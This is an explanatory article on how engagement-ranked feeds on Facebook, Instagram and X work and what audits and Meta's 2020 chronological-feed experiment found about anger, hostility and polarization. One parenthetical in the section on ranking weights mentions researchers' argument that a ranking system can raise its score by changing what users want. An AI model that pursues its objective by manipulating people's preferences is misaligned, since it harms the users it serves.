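# Engagement Ranking and Political Polarization: What Large Platform Experiments Showed

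## How engagement ranking works and how polarization is measured

Engagement ranking orders a social media feed by how likely the user is to like, comment on, share, click or linger over each post. Facebook, Instagram and X (Twitter until 2023) order their main feeds this way, and two users rarely get the same order. The older chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. All three platforms still offer a version of it in a separate tab.

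During the 2010s, many politicians, journalists and researchers came to believe that ranked feeds make politics angrier. They reasoned that people react most to posts that outrage them or flatter their side, so a system built to collect reactions will show them more of those posts, and people who see enough of them will come to dislike the other side more. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) says critics worry that feeds select for "identity-confirming, sensational, and polarizing content". Since the 2020 US election, researchers have tested parts of this reasoning in randomized experiments on Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit, with mixed results.

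Part of the trouble is that the claim bundles together three links, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others:

1. From objective to feed. The objective is the quantity a ranking system is built to maximize. If that quantity is engagement, the claim goes, divisive posts end up higher than they would under some other ordering.
2. From feed to attitudes. A person who sees those posts becomes more hostile than the same person would have become with a different feed.
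3. From individuals to society. The changes in individuals add up to a more polarized country, partly through what people say to each other and partly through what politicians and publishers learn to post.

Engagement ranking may change what appears in feeds, users' political views, or what publishers produce, and any of these effects can be absent while the others are present. A feed might be full of angry posts without changing anyone's views, because the people who see them made up their minds years ago. Or newspapers across the country might rewrite their headlines to suit the ranking, even though no single user changes measurably over a few months.

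There are also two accounts of how feeds affect political attitudes. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes one as a loop in which users engage with posts that match their politics, the system responds by showing them more of the same, and the feed narrows. In the other, the content itself polarizes users, so a post that calls the other party traitors has a harmful effect whatever the user clicked on before. The first account suggests adding more varied sources to the feed, while the second suggests ranking hostile posts lower, whichever side they come from.

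### How a feed gets its order

When someone opens Facebook, the software first gathers posts from their friends, groups and followed Pages, leaving out any that Meta has flagged for breaking its rules, according to the company's page *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026). A small, fast model then narrows these to about 500. X draws from a wider pool of posts because its main feed also recommends posts from strangers. After X published the working code of its feed in August 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that one model narrows millions of candidates to a small sample.

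Next, machine learning models estimate the chance that the user will take each of many actions on each remaining post, based on the user's past behavior and the post's author, format, age and existing reactions. Meta says Facebook uses more than 100 such models. X's model also predicts negative actions: blocking or muting the author, reporting the post, and tapping "not interested".

The software then folds all these predictions into one number, and this is where the objective enters. In its simplest form the score of a post for a user is

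score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

where each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight. The models learn the probabilities from data. People set the weights. No quantity of data can settle how many likes a comment is worth, since that depends on what the company wants from its feed, and so the weights are the closest thing to a written statement of the objective. (Some AI researchers argue that a system with such an objective can also raise its score by changing what users want.)

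Finally, the software sorts the posts by score, highest first, with some adjustments. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75 and lowers the score of each further post by the same author, so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. Facebook avoids long runs of the same type of post. The platforms then insert ads.

The weights given to likes and comments can change which post ranks first. For example, a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's angry post about immigration might compete for the top of one user's feed. The user is more likely to like the photo and more likely to comment on the angry post. If a like has a weight of 1, raising the comment weight from 2 to 5 increases the angry post's score more than the photo's and could move the angry post to the top.

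| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score, comments at 2 | Score, comments at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Immigration post | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Raising the comment weight from 2 to 5 moves the angry post above the photo, even though the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same. The order flips at a weight of exactly 3. Facebook made a similar change in 2018, when it gave comments more weight.

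Under X's published weights (0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply), the same two posts score 0.10 and 0.17, so the angry immigration post ranks first. But X also gives a predicted report a weight of −234, so the photo ranks first if this user has more than about a 3-in-10,000 chance of reporting the immigration post. An engagement formula can therefore demote hostile posts as well as promote them, provided that the people who would object to such posts see them. If a hostile post reaches only readers who agree with it, hardly anyone is likely to report it and the penalty has little effect.

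Each weight in X's ranking formula multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post. The formula does not count the reports a post has received. Soon after X published its code, people wrongly calculated from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and X's engineers had to add a note correcting them. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. For the same reason, the signal with the largest positive weight is not necessarily the one that matters most. A post's rank depends on how much its weighted predictions differ from those of competing posts. If a viewer were equally likely to comment on every candidate post, changing the comment weight from 5 to 500 would not change the order.

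### What the platforms rank for in late 2026

None of the three companies ranks posts by a single measure. Facebook combines the chance that a user will comment, share, click, watch a video or scroll straight past with predictions drawn from surveys that ask whether a post was "worth your time". It also predicts how many further comments a post will attract if the user comments on it or shares it, which favors conversation more than the user's own enjoyment. For suggested posts from accounts the user does not follow, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predictions of viewing time, likes, private shares and screenshots.

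Instagram's ranking emphasizes time spent and private sharing. The predictions in Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* include how long a user will spend on a post, whether the user will send it to someone in a direct message, and whether the first post in the feed will keep the user scrolling for the rest of the session. For suggested posts, the predictions also include a language model's rating of how informative the post is, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*.

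Meta says its ranking aims to show people what they find "valuable", and that it uses many predictions because no single one measures value perfectly. Value can't be observed directly, so ranking systems use observable behavior as a proxy. Critics of engagement ranking are in effect arguing that this behavior is a poor proxy for the value of political content. Meta publishes its list of predictions without their weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much survey answers count relative to clicks.

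X is more open about its weights. In the August code a repost had a weight of 1, a reply 5, a new follow 4 and a copied link 20. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004, according to Jopr's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the same code. Judging by the coefficients alone, 25 predicted seconds of viewing adds as much to a post's score as a 20 percent chance of a like. X may give time more weight in the future. In October its owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

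These settings change over time. Mick, a user who reads each release of X's code, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 a few months later, and that the weight on a like had risen to 0.708. X had also added labels for posts that fish for replies. The stated effect is that predicted replies to those posts stop counting, but Mick could not confirm that the last switch needed for this was on. Findings from a 2020 or 2024 experiment therefore apply to current feeds only to the extent that the old and new weights reward similar posts.

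### Polarization, outrage and the thermometer

Political scientists use the word polarization for at least two things that can change separately. Issue polarization is how far apart people's opinions are on policies such as taxes or abortion, and how consistently those opinions line up with party. It is low in a country where most voters hold a mixture of left and right positions. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. Two voters can agree on most policies and still loathe each other's party, and a feed might well change how people feel about the other party without changing their opinions on policy.

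Researchers usually measure feelings with the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 degrees (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about warmth toward the opposing party, while Stray and colleagues combined the gap in an index with questions on social distance, meaning how much contact people would accept with members of the other party. A two-degree change in warmth toward the other party is the same as a two-degree change in the gap only if feelings toward one's own party don't change.

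Outrage is anger at a perceived moral wrong, and it is distinct from polarization. Researchers measure it in social media posts by having human raters or software classify the text, and in readers by asking how angry they feel, sometimes with a short question placed in the feed. Outrage can come and go within minutes, and a feed that makes people angry does not necessarily make them like the other party less days later. A finding about outrage is therefore at best indirect evidence about polarization.

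Researchers disagree about how much polarization matters for democracy. Stray and colleagues link affective polarization to intolerance, lower trust and weaker support for democratic norms, but acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence linking it to political violence or undemocratic views. They also note that disagreement is an ordinary part of democracy, and few people would want a feed that reduced issue polarization by making everyone think alike.

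To judge whether an effect in degrees is large, researchers often compare it with the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. That rise has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, the figure Stray and colleagues use. At that rate, an intervention that narrows the gap by 1.5 degrees offsets about two and a half years of the increase.

Comparing an experiment's effect with the long-term rise in polarization is a useful way to convey its size, but it can make small effects look large. The rise began decades ago, before any engagement-ranked feed existed, so the comparison can't show how much of it social media caused. Piccardi and colleagues found a shift of 2.11 degrees after a week of altered feeds and described it as equal to about three years of change. (That implies a yearly rise of 0.7 degrees. At 0.6 degrees, the shift would equal three and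 a half years, so the comparison is only accurate to within about a year.) The long-term rise has lasted, but nobody knows whether a shift measured the day after an experiment would still be there months later.

### What an experiment can detect

Heavy social media users differ from other people in age, political interest and much else, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the feed's effect. If researchers randomly assign people to an altered or unaltered feed, the two groups will start out alike on average in every respect, including those the researchers didn't measure, so a later difference between them comes from the feed or from chance. The comparison becomes less reliable if many people drop out, especially if one group loses more people, or different kinds of people, than the other.

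Researchers can compare effects on outcomes measured on different scales by dividing each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people vary. Suppose an experiment randomly assigns 1,000 people to a chronological feed and 1,000 to keep their usual one. Three months later, the thermometer gap averages 49 degrees in the chronological group and 50 in the usual-feed group. If the SD is 25 degrees, the one-degree difference is an effect of 0.04 SD.

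The one-degree reduction could be due to chance. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in a difference between two groups of 1,000, is the SD times the square root of 2/1,000, or about 1.1 degrees here. A 95 percent confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from a reduction of 3.2 degrees to an increase of 1.2. (If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect.) The interval includes both zero and a reduction of three degrees, which is equal in size to five years of the American trend. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the feed is harmful, although newspapers would probably report that chronological feeds make no difference.

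Researchers can calculate this weakness in advance using the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that an experiment has a good chance, by convention 80 percent, of distinguishing from zero. It is about 2.8 standard errors. With 1,000 people in each group, that is 3.1 degrees, or 0.125 SD, and the experiment will often miss anything smaller. With 10,000 in each group, it falls to one degree, or 0.04 SD. If the larger experiment estimated an effect of exactly zero, the interval would extend about 0.7 degrees either side, which would rule out an effect much larger than one year of the trend. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting one year of the trend, 0.6 degrees, an experiment of this simple design would need about 27,000 people in each group.

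If researchers also ask everyone the same question before the experiment, the analysis can adjust for the differences people started with. When answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, this shrinks the standard error by 40 percent, and the small experiment could detect effects as small as 1.9 degrees instead of 3.1. Most serious studies do something like this.

A second problem with small experiments is that their statistically significant estimates tend to be too large. In the example with 1,000 people per group and no earlier survey, an estimate has to reach about 2.2 degrees before its interval excludes zero. If the true effect is one degree, every estimate that meets this threshold is more than double that. A large effect from a small study therefore deserves some discounting, even if the researchers did everything right.

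Even a very large experiment that compares users may not show what would happen if a platform changed the feed for everyone. It measures the difference between people with the altered feed and people without it, while the rest of the platform stays the same. The people with calmer feeds still read posts by authors who write for the old ranking. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform would reduce polarization more than their experiment did if it adopted their alternative rankings for everybody, partly because the people who write posts would then have different incentives. That seems plausible, but their design could not test it. Effects of one person's feed on other people, known as spillovers, can also shrink the measured difference between the groups. If someone with a calmer feed starts posting more mildly, friends in the comparison group who read those posts may soften a little too,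 which brings the two groups closer together.

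## What engagement-ranked feeds show people

Researchers study how a ranking objective affects what people see mainly through audits, which compare the posts a platform's ranking picks for real users with the posts the same users would have seen in another order, usually newest first. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed audits, run on Twitter in February 2023 without the company's help.

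### Ranked and chronological timelines on Twitter

The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked timeline, covering the screen while it worked so they couldn't read ahead. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in a random order that mixed the two timelines. Many people took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of timelines.

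For every tweet, participants judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated its leaning and said whether it expressed anger, frustration or hostility toward the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right.

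In the ranked timelines, 62 percent of political tweets expressed at least slight anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological timelines, according to the supplementary tables of Milli and colleagues. Hostility toward the other side appeared in 44 percent of the ranked political tweets and 37 percent of the chronological ones. Both timelines had about the same number of political tweets, so the ranking changed which ones people saw more than how many.

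Across all tweets, political or not, the ranking raised expressed anger by 0.47 SD, and hostility and partisanship by 0.24 SD each. These figures can make the gap look bigger than it was because the SD is for users' averages, which vary much less than single tweets do. On the rating scale, from 0 (not at all angry) to 4 (extremely angry), average anger rose from 0.35 to 0.55. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label about 25,000 of the tweets, and its labels gave much the same results as the readers' ratings.

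The ranked tweets made readers angrier than the chronological ones did, by 0.27 SD, and also slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. The researchers had predicted less anger, reasoning that platforms keep the ranking changes that bring users back and that people come back to things that please them. For political tweets alone, anger rose by 0.37 SD and the other three emotions barely changed. Readers also felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and a little better about their own (by 0.08 SD). Of the ranked political tweets, 38 percent made readers feel worse about the other side, compared with 34 percent of the chronological ones. Most tweets in both timelines did not change those feelings.

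In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported that tweets from the other side made up 16 percent of political tweets in the ranked timelines and 11 percent in the chronological ones, while the share from the reader's own side hardly changed (50 and 48 percent). For left-leaning users, ranking doubled the share of right-leaning tweets from 8 to 16 percent. For right-leaning users, the share of left-leaning tweets stayed at 21 percent. These results fit poorly with the idea that a feed narrows as users click on what they agree with, and better with the idea that any harm comes from the hostile content itself.

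About three-quarters of the participants leaned left and more than half were under 35, so they were not representative of Twitter's users. The effects on anger, hostility and feelings about the other side are probably not specific to that group, since right-leaning participants also felt worse about the left afterward.

Elon Musk's tweets are a bigger complication. They took up 1,387 places in the ranked timelines, roughly 8 percent of the total, against 151 in the chronological ones. No other account gained more than 144 places. While the audit was running, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost its owner's tweets, which Musk denied. If Platformer was right, part of the difference between the timelines had nothing to do with engagement, although engagement was still the main factor in Twitter's ranking that month.

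### What users said they wanted

Participants in the audit said which tweets they wanted, which tested a possible defense of engagement ranking, that people get angry political posts because they like them. Across all tweets, participants wanted slightly more of the ranked ones (65 percent) than of the chronological ones (63 percent). The ranking did worse on political tweets, where participants did not want 22 percent of the ranked ones, compared with 16 percent of the chronological ones. They still wanted more than half of the ranked political tweets, so it would be wrong to say that Twitter was filling feeds with politics that users hated.

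Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform. The ranking was therefore meeting its objective, even though users reported that it did slightly worse on politics. Economists usually trust what people do (their revealed preferences) more than what they say they want (their stated preferences). Someone may, for example, tell a researcher that they dislike outrage because that is the respectable answer. But people also stare at car crashes without wanting to see more of them, and a formula that counts seconds of attention would treat that staring as interest.

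The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new timeline, with ties broken at random. A second version broke ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile toward the other side. The table compares these two timelines and Twitter's own ranking with chronological order, in standard deviations.

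| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Stated preferences | Stated preferences, ties broken against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility toward the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

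Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger and hostility. Participants mostly rejected tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked their own. Tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common as in Twitter's ranking, and readers' feelings about the other side did not improve by a statistically significant amount. Ranking feeds this way might make them more pleasant but also more one-sided.

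The variant with the tie-break did better on every measure in the table, and participants wanted its tweets just as much. There were only three possible scores, so ties were common, and there was often a civil tweet that a person wanted as much as the hostile one. The simulation favored stated preferences because it used each person's actual answer about each tweet, whereas a platform would have to predict those answers from the few surveys that users fill in. It was also limited to about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter's ranking had picked.

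Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a newer study of feeds that people could use. It compared three orderings over two months and about 20 million posts. One was an engagement ranking designed to resemble those of X and Meta, one was chronological, and the third ranked very frequent posters and probably toxic posts lower and constructive conversation higher. The third feed cut exposure to toxic posts, and people still enjoyed the platform. However, the real engagement rankings have far more parts than the study's imitation.

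### Which parties and news outlets gained on Twitter

Before Musk bought Twitter, the company let its own researchers publish a much larger comparison. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on a chronological timeline, and by 2020 that group had nearly 2 million daily active accounts. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline.

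They measured amplification, which is how much more widely a set of tweets is seen among users with ranking than among users without it. If 3 percent of the ranked group and 1 percent of the chronological group saw at least one tweet from a party on a given day, the party's amplification is 3/1 − 1, or 200 percent. Zero amplification means that ranking made no difference to reach.

Between April and August 2020, Twitter's ranking amplified the major parties in all seven countries studied, some by more than 200 percent. This may be partly because people with ranked timelines spend more time on Twitter and so see more of everything, but that would not explain differences between parties. Ranking amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left in every country except Germany, where the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified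 the Conservatives by 167 percent and the Liberals by 43 percent. In Britain the figures were 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour.

The party-level results showed more amplification for the right, but when the researchers looked at politicians individually, they detected no relation between party and amplification. These findings can both be true because the party figure counts each user once, however many of the party's politicians that user sees. A party's reach therefore grows more when ranking shows its tweets to many different people than when it shows them repeatedly to the same people. The researchers did not determine why the parties differed, but suggested that they may use Twitter in different ways.

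Ranking generally amplified parties of the far left and far right, such as Die Linke in Germany and Vox in Spain, less than moderate parties. The later audit found that ranked tweets were more partisan. Both findings can be true because a member of a moderate party can write a highly partisan tweet, and Huszár and colleagues sorted tweets by the author's party, while Milli and colleagues asked readers about each tweet.

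Which news outlets gained most from Twitter's ranking depended on who rated the outlets' politics. Using AllSides ratings of American outlets, Huszár and colleagues found that ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right marginally more than the left. With Ad Fontes Media's ratings, most categories gained similar amounts, but partisan left outlets gained only 10.5 percent. The two organizations mostly agree about outlets on the right and differ about those on the left. All these numbers describe Twitter in mid-2020, and X's current ranking may well treat parties and outlets differently.

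### Which posts attract engagement

Ranked timelines heavily favor posts that collect many likes, shares and comments. In the 2023 audit, the typical ranked tweet had 744 likes and the typical chronological one had 39. Another audit from early 2023, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), found that users saw tweets with no likes 88 percent less often than they would have without ranking. Some of those tweets presumably had no likes because the ranking had shown them to few people.

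Posts about political opponents tended to be shared more in a study of 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) counted words that named the other side, such as its politicians' names or "leftist" and "far-right", and tested whether they predicted shares, controlling for factors such as follower count. Each such word was associated with about 67 percent higher odds of a share or retweet, compared with 14 percent for each negative emotional word. Words naming the poster's own side made no reliable difference. Words about the other side were also associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook.

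It is less clear that hostility explains the 67 percent. One of the most shared posts in the data, from a liberal outlet, announced in capitals that President Trump had been impeached. The post reported news, but the study counted it as language about the other side because it contained the word "Trump." The study also had no data on how many people saw each post. Facebook and Twitter were already ranking their feeds, so some posts may have been shared more because the ranking showed them to more people.

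In *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) collected 62,118 Facebook posts from partisan American accounts in July 2024 and used a language model to judge which were hostile. At the start of the month, hostile posts got 43 percent more engagement than other posts on conservative accounts and about 46 percent more on liberal ones. After a gunman shot at Trump on July 13, posts expressing solidarity with their own side got the most engagement on conservative accounts, 53 percent more than other posts, while the advantage of hostile posts fell to 20 percent. Solidarity posts also got more engagement than hostile ones on liberal accounts after President Biden left the race eight days later.

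Moral contagion is the claim that posts spread further when they use words that are both moral and emotional. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) found that each such word was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. Burton, Cruz and Hahn questioned the method in 2021 by replacing moral words with a deliberately absurd measure, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a message. The letters predicted more sharing in four of six collections of messages (quoted in Bownds, 2022, *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*).

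The effect has since held up in a more rigorous test. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) fixed their analysis in advance, repeated the original study on a larger scale and pooled the results with those of the other available studies. In the replication, each moral-emotional word was associated with 15 percent more sharing. The pooled estimate was 12 percent, with an interval from 6 to 19, so a post with three such words would get about 40 percent more shares than a similar post with none. A meaningless feature like the letter X should not consistently predict more sharing across so many datasets. The evidence is still correlational, and people who write moral-emotional posts may differ from other authors in ways that also get them more shares.

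Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested whether toxic content, meaning rude, disrespectful or hostile posts and comments, causes people to engage more. They used a browser extension to hide such content from randomly chosen users, then compared their engagement with that of other users. Stray and colleagues cite the result as causal evidence that toxic content increases engagement. A company that removed toxic posts would therefore lose engagement, at least in the short run. This matters commercially because, as ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains, platforms earn most of their money from advertising and so need people to keep looking at the screen.

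*New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news on social* (Dolan, 2025) reports on an analysis of millions of posts across seven platforms. Users tended to engage more with news that matched their platform's dominant politics. The same ranking formula could therefore produce a left-leaning feed on one platform and a right-leaning feed on another.

### Who sees political news on Facebook

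*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón and colleagues, 2023) examined how audiences sort themselves across the whole platform, which an audit of individual timelines misses. The study was part of a collaboration between Meta and outside academics. Its data covered 208 million American adults, about 35,000 websites and 640,000 links to political news from September 2020 through January 2021.

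For each link, the researchers counted the potential audience (everyone who could have seen it), the exposed audience (everyone whose feed showed it) and the engaged audience (everyone who clicked, reacted, commented or reshared). They then used an index to measure how far liberals and conservatives separated in each audience. At the website level, the index for the exposed audience was around 0.35, which means the share of conservatives in the audience was about 35 percentage points higher for the news an average conservative saw than for the news an average liberal saw.

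*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes a study which found that liberals and conservatives on Facebook differed in the posts they could have seen, differed more in the posts they saw, and differed most in the posts they engaged with. The posts people see depend on Facebook's ranking, but also on when they log in and how far they scroll, and the ranking itself uses their past clicks. Because the study was observational, with no random assignment, it cannot show how much of the separation came from ranking and how much from users' own behavior.

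People's own choices clearly mattered. News from Pages and Groups had more segregated audiences than news from friends, probably because people are more likely to choose Groups than friends for their politics. Many more websites and links had almost entirely conservative audiences than almost entirely liberal ones. This separation mattered less than the size of the study suggests, because posts with political news links made up only 3.9 percent of what American adults saw on Facebook.

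### Why audits cannot show what feeds do to people

Audits measure which posts a feed selects. Participants in the Twitter audit who said a tweet made them feel worse about the other side were reporting their reaction seconds after reading it, in a survey that had just asked them how hostile the tweet was. The same people read tweets from both timelines, so there were no separate groups whose feelings could be compared over weeks of use. The survey also made people read every tweet, including many they would ordinarily have scrolled past.

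The chronological timeline is also a poor stand-in for a neutral feed because it favors whoever posts most. In the Twitter audit, Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological timelines and only 14 times in the ranked ones, and two accounts that post shopping bargains were among the five most common in the chronological timelines. A ranked timeline will look angry next to wire headlines and discounts, even if it is no angrier than what people would choose for themselves. Chronological order can also make a feed worse in some respects. In Meta's 2020 experiment, it cut uncivil posts on Facebook by almost half but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

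The other reason is that ranking also affects the chronological timeline. People follow accounts that the ranking once recommended to them, and they see posts that friends reposted from ranked feeds or that authors wrote to do well in the ranking. The two timelines are therefore probably more alike than they would be if ranking had never existed, so an audit could understate how much ranking has changed what people read. Frequent posters have the opposite effect on the comparison, and no audit so far has measured which effect is larger.

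## Meta's 2020 experiment with a chronological feed

During the 2020 US presidential campaign, Meta, then called Facebook, let a group of academics change some people's feeds on Facebook and Instagram and track their attitudes. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months, from September 24 to December 23. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that people with the chronological feed used the platforms much less and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

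### Who ran the study

The experiment was part of a larger project, the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. Meta's researchers started the project by approaching two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram Impact Democratic Processes*, the founders of Social Science One, which arranges research partnerships between companies and universities, suggested the two professors. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics, and Meta had no veto over the choice.

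The supplement to a sister paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, describes who did what. Meta paid for the recruitment, the surveys and the participants' fees. The academics took no money from the company, including for research assistants. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. Meta's staff wrote the code that turned raw platform records into data tables and ran most of the first analyses, and the academics reviewed the work, sometimes over a shared screen. Each paper had a few "core authors", all academics, who made the final decisions on the analysis plan and the text.

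Meta could reject a proposed design on legal, privacy, or feasibility grounds. Before publication it could ask for changes only to protect confidential or personal information, so it could not block a paper because of its findings. The project's papers express time relative to an average because Meta treats the number of minutes people spend on its apps as a business secret.

On September 23, 2020, the day before the feeds changed, the team registered its hypotheses and planned analyses with a public archive, which kept them sealed until publication. Preregistration prevents researchers from trying many outcomes and reporting only the ones that worked. The team predicted that the chronological feed would reduce both affective and issue polarization. According to Iyer, the team also predicted that participants would know less about the news and the campaign and be less politically active.

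Because experimenting on voters during an election is risky, the researchers set limits in advance. They would end a treatment early if it cut people's intention to vote by significantly more than five percentage points or raised the share of untrustworthy content in their feeds by significantly more than ten. They checked on October 26 and found every effect far below the limits. They had also calculated that even if the altered feeds were as persuasive as a real campaign, the project could shift at most 49 votes in the largest state.

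### Who took part

Around the end of August 2020, Meta showed survey invitations at the top of selected American adults' feeds, sampling Facebook and Instagram users separately. Participants consented to share their activity on the platform and answer a series of surveys, and they could withdraw at any time. NORC paid them $5 to $20 for each survey after the first.

Most invitations went to heavy users. The team aimed for a sample in which 72 percent had opened the app on each of the previous 30 days and only 4 percent had opened it on fewer than 15. It also invited extra people from swing states and areas with many Black or Hispanic residents. When liberals proved more willing to join, the team sought more moderates and conservatives.

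Very few people accepted. In the project's experiment on reshared posts, 1.3 percent of those who saw the invitation did, according to Iyer. To correct for this, the researchers weighted participants so that the sample matched the platform's users on predicted politics, number of friends, political pages followed, activity and other traits. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits. For instance, people who let researchers watch what they do online may be unusually trusting, and nobody knows how such people differ in their response to a feed.

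The researchers assigned feeds at random after the second survey, so everyone had answered the same questions beforehand. They sorted people into 36 blocks by party, race, number of friends and whether they lived in a swing state, then randomized within each block to make the groups similar.

| Survey | Dates | Stage of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aug 31 – Sept 12, 2020 | Recruitment and consent |
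| 2 | Sept 8 – 21 | Before the feeds changed |
| 3 | Oct 9 – 23 | Two to four weeks in |
| 4 | Nov 4 – 18 | Straight after Election Day |
| 5 | Dec 9 – 23 | Last two weeks |
| 6 | Feb 16 – Mar 2, 2021 | After the feeds returned to normal |

Milli and colleagues note that Guess and colleagues measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, in the third, fourth and fifth surveys. The project originally had five surveys, and the team added a sixth after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

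### People used the platforms less

People with the usual ranked feed spent 73 percent more time per day on Facebook than the average monthly user in the United States, as expected in a sample with many heavy users. People with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, according to the research team's release, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). The chronological group therefore spent about 21 percent less time than the ranked group (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Some summaries, including Iyer's, wrongly give the reduction as 73 percent. The chronological group also liked, commented on and reshared fewer posts.

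The drop was bigger than some experts had expected. Dean Eckles, a former Facebook researcher, wrote down his predictions before the results came out and compared them with the findings in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023). He had predicted 8 percent, based partly on an earlier Twitter experiment and a leaked Facebook one. He suspects that the decline compounded over the three months, because people who log in less also post less, get fewer likes and comments, and so have less reason to log in. If so, short experiments understate how much engagement ranking increases engagement.

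Some of the lost time went to other apps. Tucker told Marketplace that people with the chronological Facebook feed used Instagram more. Iyer reports that time rose 36 percent on TikTok and 20 percent on YouTube, or about two hours and five and a half hours over the whole study, but does not separate Facebook participants from Instagram participants. The experiment therefore tested the combined effect of a differently ordered feed, less time spent reading it, and a little more time on apps with their own ranking systems.

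### What the chronological feed contained

The next table combines the shares and percentage changes from the team's release. The shares for the chronological feed are calculated from the other two columns.

| Type of post | Share of ranked feed | Change under chronological order | Share of chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | about 15.6% |
| Untrustworthy source, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | about 4.4% |
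| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | about 1.8% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% | about 5.6% |
| Untrustworthy source, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | about 1.6% |
| Uncivil, Instagram | 1.6% | no decrease | about 1.6% |

Facebook's ranking showed people less political content than a chronological feed would have. In *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023), Andrew Guess, one of the lead authors, said that an algorithm that predicts what most people want apparently shows them less political content, although a politically keen minority may well see more. The ranking also kept many untrustworthy posts out of people's feeds, meaning posts from users, pages and groups that had broken Meta's misinformation rules at least twice.

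But the result for incivility matches what critics of engagement ranking would expect. Facebook's ranked feed had about three-quarters more uncivil posts than its chronological feed, much as Twitter's ranked timelines had more anger and hostility in the 2023 audit. Instagram had less incivility to begin with and showed no such gap.

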